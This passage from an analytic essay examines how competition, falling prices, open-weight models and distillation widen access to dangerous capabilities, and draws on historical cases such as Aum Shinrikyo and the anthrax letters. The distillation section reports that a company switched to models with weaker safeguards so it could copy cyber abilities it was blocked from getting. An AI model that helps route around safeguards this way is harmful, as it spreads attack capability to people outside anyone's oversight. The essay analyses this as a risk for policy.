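The original model assumes that every attack succeeds, so Sotos counts only actors who can both make a weapon and deliver enough of it to end civilisation. By that standard he puts E for nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Adding s to the formula allows for failure, but each attempt still either succeeds completely or does no harm. Sotos counts a civilisation as ended when it can no longer communicate between the stars, which is a higher bar than Bostrom's. More actors could kill 15 per cent of humanity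 than could destroy that ability, so Bostrom's measure would give a larger E.

**Fixed defences.** Sotos argues that even if defenders eventually counter a given weapon, bringing E back to zero, attackers can move on to another. If biology allowed a million different attacks and each took a year to counter, the danger would last a million years. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a single cure, but it assumes that each defence works against only one attack. Clean indoor air, for example, should reduce the spread of many airborne diseases at once.

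### Which actors are most dangerous

Sotos's model treats each actor as either capable or not. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who should we fear more*, let capability vary by degree. They divide the path from intention to biological attack into a series of steps, all of which an actor must complete. Each actor has a level of "power", which combines intent with resources, and there are a great many weak actors and very few strong ones. The chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, so it is close to zero for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty.

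To get the chance of completing the whole chain, one multiplies the chances for the separate steps, which punishes weak actors severely. For illustration, take 100 strong actors who have a 90 per cent chance at each step and a million weak actors who have a 10 per cent chance:

| Steps in the chain | Strong actors who succeed | Weak actors who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53 | 1 |
| 5 | 59 | 10 |
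| 4 | 66 | 100 |
| 3 | 73 | 1,000 |

*Who Should We Fear More* finds that the perpetrator of an attack is likely to be a highly powered actor, but that weaker actors can quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of steps required falls. If an attack takes six steps, the culprit is almost certainly strong, even though weak actors outnumber strong ones by 10,000 to one, but if it takes three, the culprit is almost certainly weak. A tool that removes steps therefore helps amateurs a great deal and makes little difference to a well-funded weapons programme.

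The result changes if one step is much harder than the rest. Suppose a weak actor has a 90 per cent chance of success at each of five steps but only one chance in 100,000 at the sixth. Making the five easy steps certain would less than double the actor's overall chance, while raising the sixth to 90 per cent would multiply it by 90,000. An AI model that gives good advice on every step except the hardest might therefore add little risk until something else makes that step easy.

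People have drawn opposite lessons from this model. Montague (2023) says Sandberg and Nelson argued that weak actors, as a class, pose most of the danger, but in the model this is true only when the chain is short. The same disagreement continues in current debates. The EA Forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes most of the risk to poorly resourced actors, arguing that many would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes an article in which Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, complain that AI companies and others focus too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and organised groups.

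Much of this depends on how many hard steps remain, and that number could be different in five years. The model also can't show whether governments are more dangerous than individuals, because its definition of power includes intent. Under that definition, a government with excellent laboratories but no wish to start a pandemic would not be a powerful actor.

### What happens when both sides invest more

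Cheaper technology helps defenders as well as attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask who gains when both sides increase their investment by the same proportion. In two quite different cases, ground invasions and attacks on software, they find that rising investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their software model is the easier one to follow. A program contains N flaws. The attacker and the defender search for them separately and at random, and the attacker can use any flaw that the defender hasn't found. If each side finds x flaws, the attacker can expect to have x(N − x)/N usable ones. For a program with ten flaws, that gives:

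- 0.9 usable flaws when each side finds one
- 2.5 when each side finds five
- 0.9 when each side finds nine
- None when each side finds all ten

At first, the attacker benefits from gaps in the defender's coverage, but eventually the defender closes them all. Similarly, in an invasion, a small defending army leaves parts of the border unguarded, while a large enough one can hold all of it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce this pattern:

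1. A defender who fully covers a point can hold it.
2. With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
3. At some lower level of investment, there are gaps for the attacker to exploit.
4. The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and does real damage if it succeeds at even one.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them, so if the attacker fires more missiles and the ship fires more interceptors, more missiles get through.

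The paper leaves pathogens and terrorism to future work. Biological defence looks unpromising if each threat needs its own vaccine. Sotos cites a calculation that influenza A has about 880 million variants that differ from the original by two genetic letters. Only a small fraction would behave differently from the original, but that could still be too many to prepare for one at a time. Defences that work against whole classes of pathogen come much closer to meeting the second condition.

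Defence is also harder when a single successful attack would be catastrophic. In the software example, when each side has found 90 per cent of the flaws, the attacker expects to have 0.9 usable ones, the same number as when each side had found 10 per cent. A company can recover from one break-in, so it benefits from every improvement past the halfway point. A civilisation facing an engineered pandemic might need almost complete coverage, and to reach it would have to survive the period when growth favoured the attacker.

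Garfinkel and Dafoe identify one reason for optimism about software. If attackers and defenders use similar automated tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

### How much risk is worth accepting

The threshold formula needs a value for h, the risk that society will tolerate, and the one in 10,000 used above was arbitrary. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) offers one way to think about h. Matt Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asks whether faster science is still worthwhile if it brings forward a "time of perils", in which many more people can engineer pandemics.

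Clancy begins with a parent who can delay science by one year, which would spare the child one year of the new danger. If the yearly chance of dying from that danger is d, an extra year of it means an expected loss of 2d lifetimes, because if the child dies young, the grandchild is never born. He estimates that a year of science would improve the grandchild's life by about 0.125 per cent through higher income and 0.261 per cent through better health. The expected loss equals this gain when d is about 0.2 per cent a year.

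Clancy's fuller models give a break-even value of 0.13 to 0.15 per cent. For comparison, Covid killed about 0.1 per cent of the world's population in 2021. He takes his estimates of the actual danger from a forecasting tournament, in which generalists with good track records (superforecasters) were far less worried than biosecurity experts:

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
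| Added yearly chance of dying | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Added yearly chance of human extinction | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| How valuable the long-run future must be before faster science stops being worthwhile, in years of today's global wellbeing | 19,000–91,000 | 95–472 |

Even on the experts' figures, deaths alone don't come close to outweighing the benefits of science. In Clancy's preferred model, a dollar spent on science does 69 times as much good as giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Including the deaths the experts forecast reduces that to 48 times.

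Extinction changes the answer because it also destroys the future. On the experts' figures, anyone who values humanity's future at more than a few centuries of present wellbeing should prefer to slow science down. Clancy thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are right, and about a 6 per cent chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals. That is sensible where policies can separate them, but it doesn't help with a tool that brings both the benefit and the danger.

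In one variation of Clancy's model, the dangerous discoveries have already been made and the danger now depends only on better AI. Slowing science then no longer delays the danger, so science is worth having at any level of risk. In another, science may also help end the danger. Clancy notes that roughly 5 per cent of new academic papers after May 2020 concerned Covid, and expects researchers to respond just as quickly to engineered pandemics. Faster science could then shorten the dangerous period, provided civilisation survives the first attack in good enough condition to do research.

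Clancy's break-even point is equivalent to about a 1 per cent yearly chance of an event that kills 15 per cent of humanity. Using that as h would raise the access threshold a hundredfold. But it is not a safe limit, because it counts one extra year of danger and ignores any lasting damage to civilisation. It also weighs that danger against the benefits of all science, whereas most decisions about access concern a single tool, whose benefits are much smaller and may remain if access is limited to identified users.

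### The number nobody knows

P, the chance that a capable actor tries, contributes most of the uncertainty in the threshold formula, because every input has the same proportional effect and P is the one we know least about. Researchers can estimate E by testing what people can do with a given tool, and they can partly estimate s by testing defences, but they can't run a trial to find out how many people would end civilisation if they could.

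Sotos presents no data for his figure of one in a million. In 2018 he also worked through examples with one in ten million and one in a billion, but in 2021 he called one in a million "probably too low". The difference between one in a million and one in a billion alone changes the threshold by a factor of a thousand. Historical evidence supports only indirect estimates.

The risk can also be estimated without P, by extrapolating from past attacks. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) does this with what it calls a naive model. In earlier data on chemical and biological terrorism, attacks that killed ten times as many people were about a third as common. If that pattern held for attacks of every size, and there were one attack a year, the yearly chance of an attack that killed more than five billion people would be about 0.0014 per cent. Sotos's 180,000 actors would give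 a yearly chance of about 16 per cent that civilisation ends, which is more than 10,000 times higher. The extrapolated figure is probably too low for a world of widespread access, because it assumes that future attackers will have the same means as past ones. Sotos's figure is probably too high, for the reasons above.

When estimates differ this much, the most plausible value of P is a poor guide to policy. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that P is one in 100 million, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is one in 100,000. The weighted average is about one in a million, and 99 per cent of it comes from the less likely value. With a tolerated risk of one in 10,000 and no defences, the limit would be 10,000 capable actors using the most plausible value, but only about 100 using the average.

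## Why competition widens access

The number of capable actors is an input to the threshold formula, and it depends partly on what companies choose to sell, to whom and at what price. According to premises 2 and 4, competition pushes those choices towards wider access, and nothing else in the market keeps capability below the dangerous level.

### A restriction that doesn't pay

Suppose a company sells a tool that has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of enabling a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. The company could prevent this harm by turning some customers away, which would reduce its profit by $50 million a year. This would be worthwhile for society, because each dollar of lost profit would prevent $200 of expected harm.

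Restricting the product is a bad deal for the company, because the most it could lose in the disaster is its own value. If it is worth $1 billion, its expected loss is $1 million a year, so restricting the product would leave it $49 million a year worse off. It therefore keeps selling to everyone. The rest of the harm falls on people outside the sale, which economists call an externality.

Restricting access would save the company money if it bore more than half a per cent of the harm. A company worth $100 billion might bear that much, since a one-in-1,000 chance each year of losing everything is an expected loss of $100 million a year. This assumes that courts could trace the disaster to the product and that restriction would still cost only $50 million, though a larger company would probably lose more sales. Suppliers with little to lose have the weakest reason to be careful.

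If the owners restrict the product anyway, out of conscience, a rival can serve the customers they turn away. If nine in ten of the dangerous customers find another supplier, the same $50 million prevents only $1 billion of harm. That is still good value for society, but the careful company has given up income to a less careful one. The problem gets worse with more suppliers. If ten companies each have an independent 90 per cent chance of restricting the product, the chance that all ten will do so is 35 per cent.

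If all ten companies restricted, at $50 million each, the total cost would be a twentieth of the harm prevented. Companies that would never restrict alone might therefore welcome a rule that bound them all. The rule could also cost each company less than $50 million, because part of that sum is business lost to rivals that don't restrict.

Nielsen makes the same point more generally. Many aspects of safety are roughly public goods, which people enjoy whether or not they pay, and he argues that the market as currently constructed undersupplies them. In his essay on wise optimism, he adds that the market is likely to oppose some kinds of safety. His argument is economic reasoning, without a measurement of the shortfall, and it applies only to some kinds of safety. A business choosing an AI model will pay for one that doesn't leak its data or delete its files, but has much less reason to pay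 for one that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon.

### Falling prices

Biology has the longest record of prices. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, so the price halved roughly every 14 months. Synthesising DNA matters more for weapons than sequencing it, and the price of synthesis has fallen more slowly, from several dollars per genetic letter in the early 2000s to less than ten cents. Companies also sell benchtop synthesisers, which print short strands of DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The French company DNA Script launched one in 2021. A laboratory that prints its own DNA no longer has to order it from a supplier who might check the order.

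AI prices have fallen at a similar rate or faster, depending on the measure. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of a token, the fragment of text by which AI companies charge, fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The price of economy models halved every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years. These figures understate the fall in the price of useful output, because a token from a 2026 model is worth far more than one from 2020. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed score on standard tests falls by a factor of about five to ten each year. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test, but cautioned that the steepest falls were recent and might not last.

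If the price falls tenfold each year, work that costs $100,000 when a capability first appears will cost $100 three years later, or $800 if the price falls fivefold each year. The newest capabilities can still be expensive. OpenAI reportedly spent $3,000 just on running a model to get a breakthrough score on one reasoning test. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that running costs will remain a burden, because recent training methods mainly help models make use of longer outputs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level still falls fast. High prices therefore seem to delay wide access by a few years at most.

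Competition is only one cause of these price falls. Better chips and more efficient algorithms would also cut a monopolist's costs, although it could keep more of the savings. Even at low prices, a company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor users, refuse requests and ban people, but it loses these controls once it publishes the weights.

### From the frontier to a gaming computer

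Dangerous capabilities become hard to control once an open-weight model has them, so it matters how far such models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimates this gap in *Open-weight models*, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does so in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Capability | Source | When published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
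| General | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber, open models from January to September 2025 | AISI | July 2026 | 6–10 months |
| Cyber, leading open models in mid-2026 | AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The general figures for how far open models lag behind closed ones may be too low, because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. A company that withholds a capability gains about half a year before an open model matches it, though the estimates don't show clearly whether the gap is closing. AISI describes this period as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have anything as good without the same safeguards.

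In July, AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had made in April. By September, an open model had apparently caught up on at least one important skill. The Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) cite an American developer's finding that the latest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to release.

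Open models are also cheaper to run. A long simulated network attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. On shorter tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much.

The largest open models need server hardware, which people can rent, but smaller ones run on home computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. At that pace, a capability could move from the most advanced laboratory to a private computer in about a year, and no supplier can see what the user does there. The real delay may be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to have been tuned for the tests used to compare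 models.

### Copying a rival's model

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models because it saves computing power. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies to distil Claude without permission, using networks of fraudulent accounts. Alibaba ran the largest campaign, in which Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used material from it to help train its Qwen models.

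Selling public access to a model also helps rivals build a substitute if they can learn from its answers. The substitute doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic's experiments suggest that distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. If that is right, refusing dangerous questions isn't enough to stop competitors from copying the ability to answer them.

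Zhipu's campaign is an example of a customer switching models to avoid safeguards. Its staff first tried to copy the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but Fable's safeguards made the attempt much less productive. Anthropic then saw them switch to another American company's leading model and to Opus 4.6, expressly because they thought the safeguards on those models were weaker. Opus 4.6 is an older Anthropic model, so one of the company's own products had become a way around Fable's safeguards.

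Anthropic detected no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. This suggests that limiting a model to selected customers makes it harder to copy, although some attempts may have gone undetected. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping these competitors. The number of exchanges measures how much material the competitors collected, but not how much it improved their models.

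### Why companies give models away

A company can make money by selling a model to everyone, but it can also profit from publishing one for free. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional advisory commission, explains that wide adoption leads other developers to improve and adapt a model, which attracts more users. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A company that is behind can publish its models for free to weaken a leader's hold on the market.

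The House committee chairs spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Their report, published in November 2026, concluded that the models were cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on servers in the United States to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families, and neither company had paid the developers anything.

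Spending data therefore miss much of this use. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reported that in July 6.1 per cent of the AI-buying businesses in one payment company's data paid for services that host open and Chinese models, up from 4.5 per cent in January. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers may not appear in that figure.

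Businesses that benefit from cheap models can end up lobbying against restrictions on them. In July, TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reported that the largest American technology companies were resisting broad limits on Chinese open-weight models. They may well be right that such limits would do more harm than good, but their resistance is also what we would expect from the externality argument, since they would bear the cost of restriction and only a small part of the danger.

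The chairs' evidence also complicates premise 2. They report that Chinese developers are absorbing heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing, so rivalry between governments, as well as between firms, is widening access. Free release may not last. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. A change of policy could slow the spread of future capabilities, but people would still have the models they have already downloaded. The chairs' main concern is American dependence on China. Their report is good evidence of how quickly businesses adopt a cheap, capable model, but much weaker evidence of whether this brings mass destruction closer.

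### Goods that never became cheap

Competition can't make a product common if a necessary input stays scarce. Nielsen notes that nobody knows an easy way to make the plutonium for a crude nuclear bomb, though the rest of the bomb may be alarmingly simple.

Law can also stop a market from growing. The United States banned the sale to civilians of machine guns made after May 1986, and the older ones that remain legal now sell for many thousands of dollars, despite forty years of competition between gunmakers. The ban has worked less well against small illegal devices that make an ordinary pistol fire automatically, partly because people can 3D-print them. Governments find it easier to regulate a few factories than a design that anyone can copy, and an open-weight model is more like the design.

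Insurance can make safety profitable without a ban. In nineteenth-century New England, mutual insurers charged lower premiums to factories with good fire protection. This worked because fires were common enough to show which precautions were effective, and because the factory owner bore much of the loss. Neither condition holds for a rare catastrophe that harms strangers. When private insurers would not cover the full cost of a major nuclear accident, Congress capped the liability of plant operators in 1957. The cap helped create an industry, but it reduced the share of an accident's cost that operators would bear.

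Reputation has a similar limit, because it works best when failures are frequent, visible and easy to trace. Anthropic's investment in Fable's safeguards, which frustrated Zhipu, shows that a company in a competitive market will sometimes pay for restrictions.

Liability, insurance and reputation can all give companies a financial reason to restrict access. These incentives are weakest against civilisational disasters, because the damage would exceed any company's assets and there might be no courts left to hear a claim.

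### What open release gives back

A seller ignores harm to strangers, but it also ignores benefits to them that it can't charge for, and an open-weight model can provide many of these. Airbnb and DoorDash got useful software for the cost of running it. In the example above, suppose the restriction would also cost customers $500 million a year in lost benefits. It would still be worth having if the expected harm were $10 billion, but not if the harm were $100 million. Expert estimates can differ by this much. The two groups of forecasters in Clancy's comparison differed by a factor of more than 100 on the added risk of extinction.

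Some of the benefits go to defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach, and that the networking company Cisco has released open models that search for software flaws. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do.

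The available evidence doesn't settle this argument. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it covers only three months, and a poll of individuals would probably miss many attacks on companies. Epoch AI also found in October that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Faster updates would help, but the organisations that update slowest would remain exposed.

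Research is a clearer benefit of open weights. Some safety research, including part of AISI's work on understanding how models behave, requires direct access to a model's weights. Outside scientists can do little of this research on a closed model unless its owner agrees. AISI adds that users of open-weight models can keep their data private and that no provider can alter or withdraw a model they depend on.

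Open models also give customers and governments bargaining power. If three or four companies controlled all the capable AI systems, they could raise prices, cut off users and perhaps come to dominate politics. A free alternative limits their power to do so. People who fear such concentration often also fear the remedies for misuse, because many of those remedies would put control of AI in a few hands. But a catastrophe would probably lead governments to centralise control quickly, so supporters of wide access have their own reason to want strong defences first.

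These benefits don't require every capability to be open. A researcher can learn a lot from a year-old model, and a business summarising support calls doesn't need a model that can write exploits. The case for releasing a capability is strongest where defenders can use it as quickly as attackers, and weakest where one successful early attack would do irreversible damage.

### When the dangerous part spreads too

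Competition spreads whatever customers will pay for. It is most likely to spread the dangerous part of a technology under three conditions:

- Ordinary customers want the same capability that an attacker needs, so removing it would cost the seller a lot of business.
- People can copy the capability without a scarce input.
- At least one capable supplier is beyond the reach of the law and has little to fear from lawsuits or a bad reputation.

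Nuclear power meets none of these conditions well. Its customers want electricity, which they can get without handling plutonium, and a reactor cannot be copied like a file. DNA synthesis meets them only in part. Very few customers need genetic material from a dangerous pathogen, so a company that refuses those orders loses little income. But checking every order costs money, so a supplier that skips the checks can undercut the others.

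AI for computer security meets all three. Paying customers want a model that finds flaws in software, and attackers need the same skill. Zhipu published a model with that skill while on a US government trade blacklist, which shows how little leverage American law had over it. Competition has already spread this skill to attackers as well as customers, although attacks on software have so far fallen far short of devastating civilisation.

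It is harder to tell how far competition in AI will widen access to biological weapons. Students, doctors and drug companies all want a model that reasons well about biology, and a general model may acquire much of that ability even if its developer leaves out the most sensitive material. But a biological attack also takes laboratory skill and physical materials, which nobody can download. Competition will mostly spread knowledge that trained biologists already have, unless AI can replace most of that laboratory skill, in which case it will spread dangerous capabilities too.

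## The historical record of people who had the means

Selling a dangerous capability widely does no harm if nobody who gets it wants to use it. Some people have already had the means to kill on a large scale, and others have tried hard to get them. Their behaviour is the best available evidence for the probability that a capable actor attacks, which is the least certain number in the threshold formula.

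### Why only nine states have the bomb

In 1963, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. At the start of 2026 there were nine, with about 12,187 weapons, according to *World nuclear forces* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearly count. As far as anyone knows, no group outside government has ever had a nuclear weapon.

One possible reason is that bombs are hard to design. In the spring of 1964, Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, began to test this by asking two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a bomb using only published material. The test became known as the Nth Country Experiment (National Security Archive, 2025). A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left in 1966. Supervisors communicated with the physicists only in writing, so that their facial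 expressions would not reveal whether the work was on the right track.

By the end of 1966, after three person-years of work, they had a design for a plutonium bomb that a truck could carry. James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. Making the plutonium would have been far harder. The experiment's estimate was that the reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, very roughly $600 million in today's money, and need several hundred people to run them.

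Nobody built the bomb, and government reviewers have blacked out so much of the record that, according to the Nuclear Museum, the public can't determine whether the design would have worked. Frank put the physicists in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. Robert Selden, one of the physicists in the experiment, said decades later that a terrorist group could certainly build a bomb if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

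The nuclear record is almost no evidence about what people outside government would do with a bomb, because the material is so scarce that only a few governments have been able to build one.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and it wanted to bring about the end of the world. It began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio run by Chizuo Matsumoto, who later called himself Shoko Asahara. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* recounts that Asahara first taught that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan.

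Much of what is known about the cult's weapons comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the study, and his team interviewed senior members of the cult, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had apparently never questioned them in detail about biological weapons, since only the chemical ones had hurt anyone.

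The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and built its own production plants. The head of its biological programme, Seiichi Endo, had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology. Between 1990 and 1993, members sprayed what they hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax near sites including the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, including members who exposed themselves by accident. Neighbours of one of the cult's buildings complained about the smell, and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway.

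Bleek thinks the cult most likely failed because it never obtained a harmful strain of either organism, and that several other obstacles would have stopped it if it had. The cult had little practical experience with bacteria. At the launch of the study, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Aum also bought land in Australia, hoping to find and mine uranium for a nuclear weapon.

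Sarin, a nerve agent, was the only unconventional weapon that Aum got to work. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000, according to Fox News. Amodei's figure of 14 deaths includes a woman who died in 2020. CNAS counts 20 deaths from sarin across this attack and an earlier one in the city of Matsumoto. Aum also murdered several people by ordinary means.

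Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took Aum's failure as a sign of how hard it is to carry out a biological attack on that scale. Danzig's team drew a less comforting lesson, that even a bungling group can succeed through persistence and luck if it has time for trial and error. Police interrupted Aum partly by accident in 1990, when they arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase and the cult dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected a raid.

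Aum lacked the tacit knowledge that people now fear AI could supply, and better advice might have got it further. But the cult also ignored evidence it already had. It tested its supposed toxin on mice, which were unharmed, and sprayed it around Tokyo anyway. An adviser could not have done much if the cult had ignored its advice too, though one available at any hour would have had many more chances to be heard.

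### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Bleek counts the letters and Aum's programme as the only known attempts outside government to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon.

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for decades at an army laboratory, carried out the 2001 anthrax letter attacks alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court heard the case. A 2011 review by the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from.

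If the FBI was right, one insider carried out a deadly anthrax attack because he already had the skill, the organism and the laboratory. Aum had millions of dollars and failed to do the same. Controls that keep outsiders away from dangerous material would not have stopped him. But he apparently didn't want to kill as many people as he could. Some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin, and the FBI suggested that he hoped to revive support for his vaccine work. Anthrax also doesn't normally spread from person to person. A capable actor may be willing to kill a few people without wanting to kill millions, so a count of past attacks will overstate the apocalyptic residual.

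### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

Ordinary people have had easy access to some less destructive weapons. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin traces the history of two of them in *Power to the People* (2020). She distinguishes closed technologies that governments control, such as nuclear weapons, from open ones that anyone can buy and adapt. In her account, violent groups usually wait until a new technology is cheap, simple, portable and easy to hide before they use it.

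Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction. In 1880, Russian revolutionaries used it to bomb the Winter Palace, and over the next four decades anarchists and nationalists set off bombs across Europe and the United States. Cronin argues that cheap newspapers helped the bombings spread by making bombers famous and giving others the idea. The Kalashnikov rifle, which the Soviet army adopted in 1949, also spread, on a larger scale. Governments gave it to allies and rebels and licensed other countries to make it, and there may now be 100 million Kalashnikovs.

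Some people with access to explosives and guns repeatedly used them to kill strangers, which counts against hoping that nobody will misuse a widely available weapon. But the harm from each attack was limited. The Wall Street bombing of 1920 killed 38 people, and ten gunmen killed 166 in Mumbai in 2008. Each further attack needed additional explosives or gunmen, which gave governments time to respond. Britain, for example, rushed through a new explosives law in 1883, during a dynamite campaign by Irish republicans. A weapon that spreads by itself would not give governments that time.

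Rifles have killed far more people in wars than in terrorist attacks, so a count of attacks on civilians understates the harm that the spread of rifles has done.

### Do skill and the wish to kill rarely meet?

Joy and Amodei argue that the worst weapons have killed so few people outside war because mass destruction takes both motive and ability, and so far few people have had the ability. Amodei adds that motive and ability may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and therefore a lot to lose. A "disturbed loner" may want to kill but lacks the ability. Amodei treats Ivins, Aum and Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who posted bombs for 17 years, as rare exceptions. He fears that AI will give the loner the abilities of a virologist.

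Suppose one skilled person in 100,000 would attempt a massacre, and one unskilled person in 10,000. If only 10,000 skilled people have the means, the expected number of attackers is 0.1. If a tool gives the same means to a million unskilled people, it rises to about 100. The number of people with the means has then grown a hundredfold, but the expected number of attackers has grown a thousandfold.

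#### The education of terrorists

Research on terrorists seems at first to contradict Amodei. Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková (2003) found that 47 per cent of 129 Hezbollah fighters who had died in action had at least a secondary education, against 38 per cent of the Lebanese population they used for comparison. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that nearly half of the Islamist militants whose university subject they could establish had studied engineering.

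Amodei replies that both things can be true. If an attack takes a lot of skill, only skilled people will succeed, even if most skilled people are unwilling to try. In the calculation above, every successful attacker would be skilled until the tool arrived, although skilled people were ten times less willing. Groups may also turn away less able volunteers, as the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita has shown in a model, so the members researchers can study are better educated than the people who wanted to join.

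This answers the objection but also makes the claim hard to test. It would be fairer to test it on violence that takes little skill. Ordinary murder is much more common among people with little schooling, which fits Amodei's view, but many murders are impulsive and so provide little evidence about someone who plans for months.

Aum is a more awkward case for the theory, because having more to lose restrains skilled people only while they still care about losing it. Of the five men who released sarin on the trains, one was a heart surgeon and three had studied physics. They hadn't joined to kill. Asahara drew them into violence later, and Bleek describes how each crime made the next one easier and leaving harder.

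#### Airline pilots

The record of airline pilots comes closer to a measured rate. Each pilot has the means to kill a hundred or more people on almost any working day. Airlines and regulators vet them, doctors examine them regularly, and they have the kind of career that Amodei describes.

Investigators have attributed at least six airliner crashes since 1980 to a pilot's deliberate act:

| Year | Airline | Deaths |
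|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Japan Airlines | 24 |
| 1994 | Royal Air Maroc | 44 |
| 1997 | SilkAir | 104 |
| 1999 | EgyptAir | 217 |
| 2013 | LAM Mozambique | 33 |
| 2015 | Germanwings | 150 |

American investigators reached this conclusion about the SilkAir and EgyptAir crashes, but the official Indonesian and Egyptian inquiries did not. The list leaves out unexplained losses such as Malaysia Airlines flight 370 in 2014.

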